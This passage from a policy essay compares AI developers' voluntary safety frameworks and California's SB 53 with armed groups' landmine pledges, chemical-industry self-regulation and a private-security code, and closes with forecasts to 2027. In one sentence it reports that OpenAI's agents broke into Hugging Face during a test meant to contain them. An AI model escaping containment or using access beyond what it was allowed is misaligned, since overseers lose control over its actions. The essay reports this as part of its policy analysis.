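California's maximum fine is probably too small to have this effect on its own. For any company large enough to face it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A lawsuit could do the company much more harm than the fine, through legal fees, bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents. The EU's fines are large enough to matter by themselves.

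Lawmakers can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires companies to address certain subjects, so they cannot avoid liability by saying nothing about them, but it lets them largely decide how precise to be. Its rule on false statements also excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, which should reduce the risk of disclosing an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

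A company can also keep its legal duties and its wider ambitions in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the two could encourage bolder voluntary promises, because breaking one would not automatically breach the statutory framework. It could also lead companies to put only the legal minimum in the document that regulators enforce.

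### Changes to frameworks since the laws took effect

If the argument is right, frameworks should become less specific once penalties apply. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and by June 2026 three rivals had weakened or dropped similar pledges.

But much of the weakening came before SB 53. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, months before California's governor signed the law. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in most of the frameworks they reviewed in 2025. SB 53's penalties cannot have caused vagueness that already existed, although companies may have expected some form of regulation.

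Anthropic's stated reasons for its 2026 revision included competitors, unreliable tests and the lack of government action. The revision does not look like a simple attempt to avoid liability, though a company might not admit that motive. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports, which contain many specific claims that a regulator could check.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the argument somewhat better. It applied stricter alignment standards to new models before writing them into its framework. Anthropic likewise announced a 14-day wait before using new models for research, but did not add it to its policy. Keeping a new rule out of a formal framework makes it easier to abandon and may reduce legal exposure. But both companies were responding to fast-moving events and may have acted before settling on the wording.

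The EU code is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Several companies promised not to proceed if risks were unacceptable, even though the Act behind the code carries much larger fines than California's law. They may have done so because many competitors signed the same text, because refusing would not have released them from the Act, or because they could choose their own criteria for unacceptable risk.

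A better test would compare the wording of frameworks before and after January 2026, including frameworks from developers too small to fall under SB 53's main duties. If liability is the cause, large developers should have made their promises vaguer, while smaller developers changed theirs less. If competition is the cause, both groups should have weakened the promises that would slow them down, whether or not a regulator could enforce them.

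## How far the findings on armed groups apply to developers

The only penalty for breaking the landmine deed is publicity. Little else enforced AI developers' commitments before California's law took effect, and little else enforces much of what they still promise beyond the legal minimum. The armed groups' record is therefore a reasonable place to look for what makes an unenforced promise last. But only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, the oldest of which dates from 2023. These are too few cases to confirm a pattern found among armed groups, though a clear counterexample can still count against one.

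### Whose approval the actor needs

In Jo's data, armed groups that needed the approval of people who care about humanitarian conduct were more likely to restrain themselves. Developers need customers, investors, employees and governments, and each seems to protect the promises that serve its own interests. OpenAI's customers want AI agents they can trust, and OpenAI cancelled a model that fell short of that. But hardly any customer would notice if the company's security were too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models.

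The developers' record fits Jo's theory only where the audience both values restraint and can withhold something the company needs. Google's employees met both conditions in 2018, when they could resign over military work. The Pentagon could also withhold a great deal from Anthropic, but it wanted the company to drop its limits.

Because developers seek profit, an audience that rewards restraint is harder to find. A secessionist movement wants recognition, which only governments can give, whereas a developer's revenue comes from customers. A customer who switches to a more careful company bears the whole burden of switching but shares the benefit of a safer industry with everyone else.

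### What restraint costs

Armed groups used more mines during active fighting, and many made their promises near peace talks, when they probably expected to need their weapons less. Of the findings on armed groups, this one best fits the developers' record. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the promise that could have halted its work. Google gave up its weapons pledge after rivals had begun to accept military work. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on military use, which put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

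Over time, though, armed groups tend to sacrifice less by keeping their promises, while developers sacrifice more. A mine's military value usually ends with the war. Nearly half of the deed's signatories were no longer active by 2012, so many had to keep their promise only while it was getting easier. Developers made their first promises before their models were very dangerous, and those promises have since become harder to keep.

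If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a company that stops work for three months while its rivals continue falls as far behind as it once would have in six. Developers' promises will therefore probably be less durable than one would expect from the armed groups' record.

### Several rivals instead of one enemy

The findings on reciprocity apply least well to developers. Gleditsch and colleagues found that armed groups used mines more where the government had joined the ban. Developers, by contrast, have made their promises depend on their rivals' conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote escape clauses tied to what another company did, and Google's executives cited global competition when the company dropped its pledge. Competition can be an excuse as well as a reason, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their clauses before either needed an excuse.

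A rebel group often worries mainly about one army, but a developer that pauses loses ground to every company that doesn't, and a single holdout can undo an agreement among the rest. If five rivals each had an 80% chance of matching a pause, independently of one another, the chance that all five would match it would be about 33%. In practice, companies watch one another, so the real chance could be higher.

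In this respect developers look more like the five states that left the Ottawa Convention in response to a neighbour that had never joined it.

Unlike enemies in a war, rival companies share an interest in protecting their industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict regulation for all of them. Each company therefore benefits from the others' caution, but would prefer to leave the burden to them.

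### Control over members, and over AI agents

Field research suggests that a hierarchy passes down whatever its leaders want, so an armed group's conduct depends heavily on what it teaches and punishes. Developers have less trouble with obedience, because fighting doesn't cut their managers off from staff. Anthropic's known lapses, such as its late tests and the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, look like mistakes rather than disobedience.

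Employees of AI developers can also restrain their leaders, which fighters can rarely do. An AI engineer who objects to an order can usually find another well-paid job. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's staff have an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy. However, staff who own shares in the company may hesitate to challenge its leaders.

An AI agent may be the closest counterpart to an undisciplined fighter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that should have contained them. A company can therefore break a promise about safe testing even if all its leaders and employees mean to keep it. Research on armed groups offers little guidance here, because Hoover Green's findings on political education concern people and may not hold for the training of AI models.

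### What outsiders can check

Geneva Call's inspectors found signatories willing to open their camps and answer accusations, but could not always determine whether a group had complied. Outside reviews of developers have had similar results. METR, for example, corrected Anthropic's account of its progress, but could not publish most of the key evidence.

Signatories of the landmine deed agree in advance to inspections, whereas Anthropic accepted METR's October review on terms that allowed the company to veto it. The company's policy does require a yearly outside check, but Williams and Freund describe this as a review of its main procedural commitments, so a reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time without knowing whether the model is safe.

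States also avoid strong inspection when they can. Bongard and Somer report that 150 states had joined the UN convention against torture by February 2012, but only 62 had joined its optional protocol, which provides for regular inspections of prisons.

Harm from AI can also be much less visible than harm from a mine. A developer that skips a safety test may see no consequences for years, even if the risk is serious. If a model created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would still be about 90%. A clean record would be weak evidence that the company had kept the risk low.

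### Who can rewrite the promise

An armed group cannot edit the deed it signs, though it may state written reservations when signing the children's deed (Geneva Call, 2023). Geneva Call decides whether to allow these reservations and reviews them periodically. It has also said that it might repudiate a deed after persistent serious violations.

Gleditsch and colleagues note that no signatory had formally left the landmine deed by 2009. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. This difference doesn't show that armed groups keep their commitments better than developers do, because a group that wants to use mines again gains little by announcing it. It can lay them secretly and hope that nobody traces them. A developer can lawfully edit its framework and follow the new version, but it could be fined in California for ignoring the existing version.

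Evidence about how often promises are broken may therefore reveal little about how often they are revised. Suppose ten armed groups and ten developers each abandon a promise because it has become too hard to keep. The groups break theirs in secret, and inspectors catch two of them. Nine developers rewrite their frameworks, and the tenth is caught ignoring its own. The groups would have two proven breaches and the developers one, although all 20 promises had failed. Geneva Call's figure of one conclusive violation among 41 signatories also counts only proven breaches, so it cannot be used to predict how often developers will keep their original terms.

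Developers have also made promises in a shared text that no single company can edit. By one count, eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not honour them. The wording stayed the same, and these companies broke their promises much as an armed group would. Who controls the text may therefore affect how a promise fails more than whether it fails. Preventing companies from changing the wording of their safety frameworks would stop them from diluting it, but some might then ignore the text or refuse to sign.

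The closest armed-group counterpart to a safety framework is a code of conduct, which leaders can rewrite. The Taliban replaced theirs twice in four years and made the rule on captured drivers much harsher. One group's code is far too little evidence to estimate how often leaders weaken their own rules. When a developer revises its framework openly, employees, customers and lawmakers can at least see what has changed and respond.

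### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Chemical companies are a closer comparison. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme to improve safety and reduce pollution.

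All members of the association had to take part in the programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The Seoul commitments similarly let each company choose its own limits on risk.

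King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme with data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business.

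Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method uses only data from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

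Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the selection effect. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push its owner to join Responsible Care. The owner's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar non-member plants gives a fairer estimate of what membership does.

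The published study covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining the programme offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

The method assumes that owners do not spread cleaner technology from one plant to another. If they do, the pressure in New Jersey could also reduce pollution in Louisiana directly. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft, which measured pollution relative to plant size, found an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis and no overall reduction in any. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not cut pollution.

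Gleditsch and colleagues found the opposite for the landmine deed, which seemed to work once they had corrected for selection. The deed bans a specific weapon and allows inspections, whereas Responsible Care at that time let companies choose their own targets and assess their own performance. Either difference could explain the opposite results, as could the weaknesses in how both studies corrected for selection.

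Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and found that the programme improved members' safety. An explosion damages the company's plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If the same holds for developers, their commitments should work best against failures that embarrass or harm the company, and worst against risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

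The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. So commitments could reassure the public about a whole industry without reducing the harm it does.

### What certification added

Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

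Certification may have had a small effect that these studies missed. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without checking whether the company pollutes less. The six AI companies that agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December could likewise end up with audits that confirm they have a system for managing safety without checking whether it makes them safer.

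Some voluntary programmes have done better. In 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participants in 33/50, a US government programme, cut toxic emissions more than non-participants did. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

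King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees on the association that American nuclear operators set up to police themselves. The association twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition among the operators, so an operator had less to lose by being careful. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator licenses their models.

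### The code for private security companies

Private security companies work for profit, as developers do, and many carry weapons, as armed groups do. In 2010, 58 of them signed an international code of conduct in Geneva that includes rules on the use of force and staff vetting. No company can change the code on its own. In 2013 governments, companies and civil society organisations set up an association to certify and monitor its members and handle complaints.

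More than 700 companies had signed the code by then, but fewer than 200 joined the association at the start. The signing game predicts such a drop when checks become stricter, although some companies may have just wanted to avoid the fees and paperwork. Some government customers have since made membership a condition of their contracts, which gives companies a commercial reason to accept oversight.

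The code's effect on conduct is harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because there is no public register of security companies' abuses comparable to the plant-by-plant data on chemical emissions. The code is therefore more useful as evidence of which companies accept oversight than of how oversight affects them.

### Expectations to the end of 2027

The percentages below are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Each expectation runs to the end of 2027.

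1. **At least two of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta will weaken or remove a specific commitment in their safety frameworks (85%).** All four had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause by June 2026, and the cost of restraint is still rising.
2. **Revisions of this kind will outnumber breaches established by a court or regulator (85%).** Revision is cheaper and usually lawful, and courts are slow. A run of proven breaches would suggest that the new laws had made violations easier to detect.
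3. **No frontier developer will choose to halt work on its most capable models for three months or more while a major rival continues (85%).** Anthropic's six-week delay is the reason not to go higher.
4. **Anthropic will still refuse to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (65%).** Dropping either limit would be conspicuous, but the government could renew its pressure, and Anthropic has not ruled out autonomous weapons for ever.
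5. **The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice will lose fewer commitments than its signatories' own frameworks (75%).** If the shared text weakened just as fast, ownership of the wording would matter less than the contrast between deeds and frameworks suggests.
6. **At most one of the six companies that agreed to hire safety auditors will let them publish their findings without its approval (75%).** None of the 12 frameworks reviewed in 2025 promised outside evaluators that freedom, and certification did little for Responsible Care. If several companies allowed it, they would have accepted more scrutiny than most states accept over their prisons.
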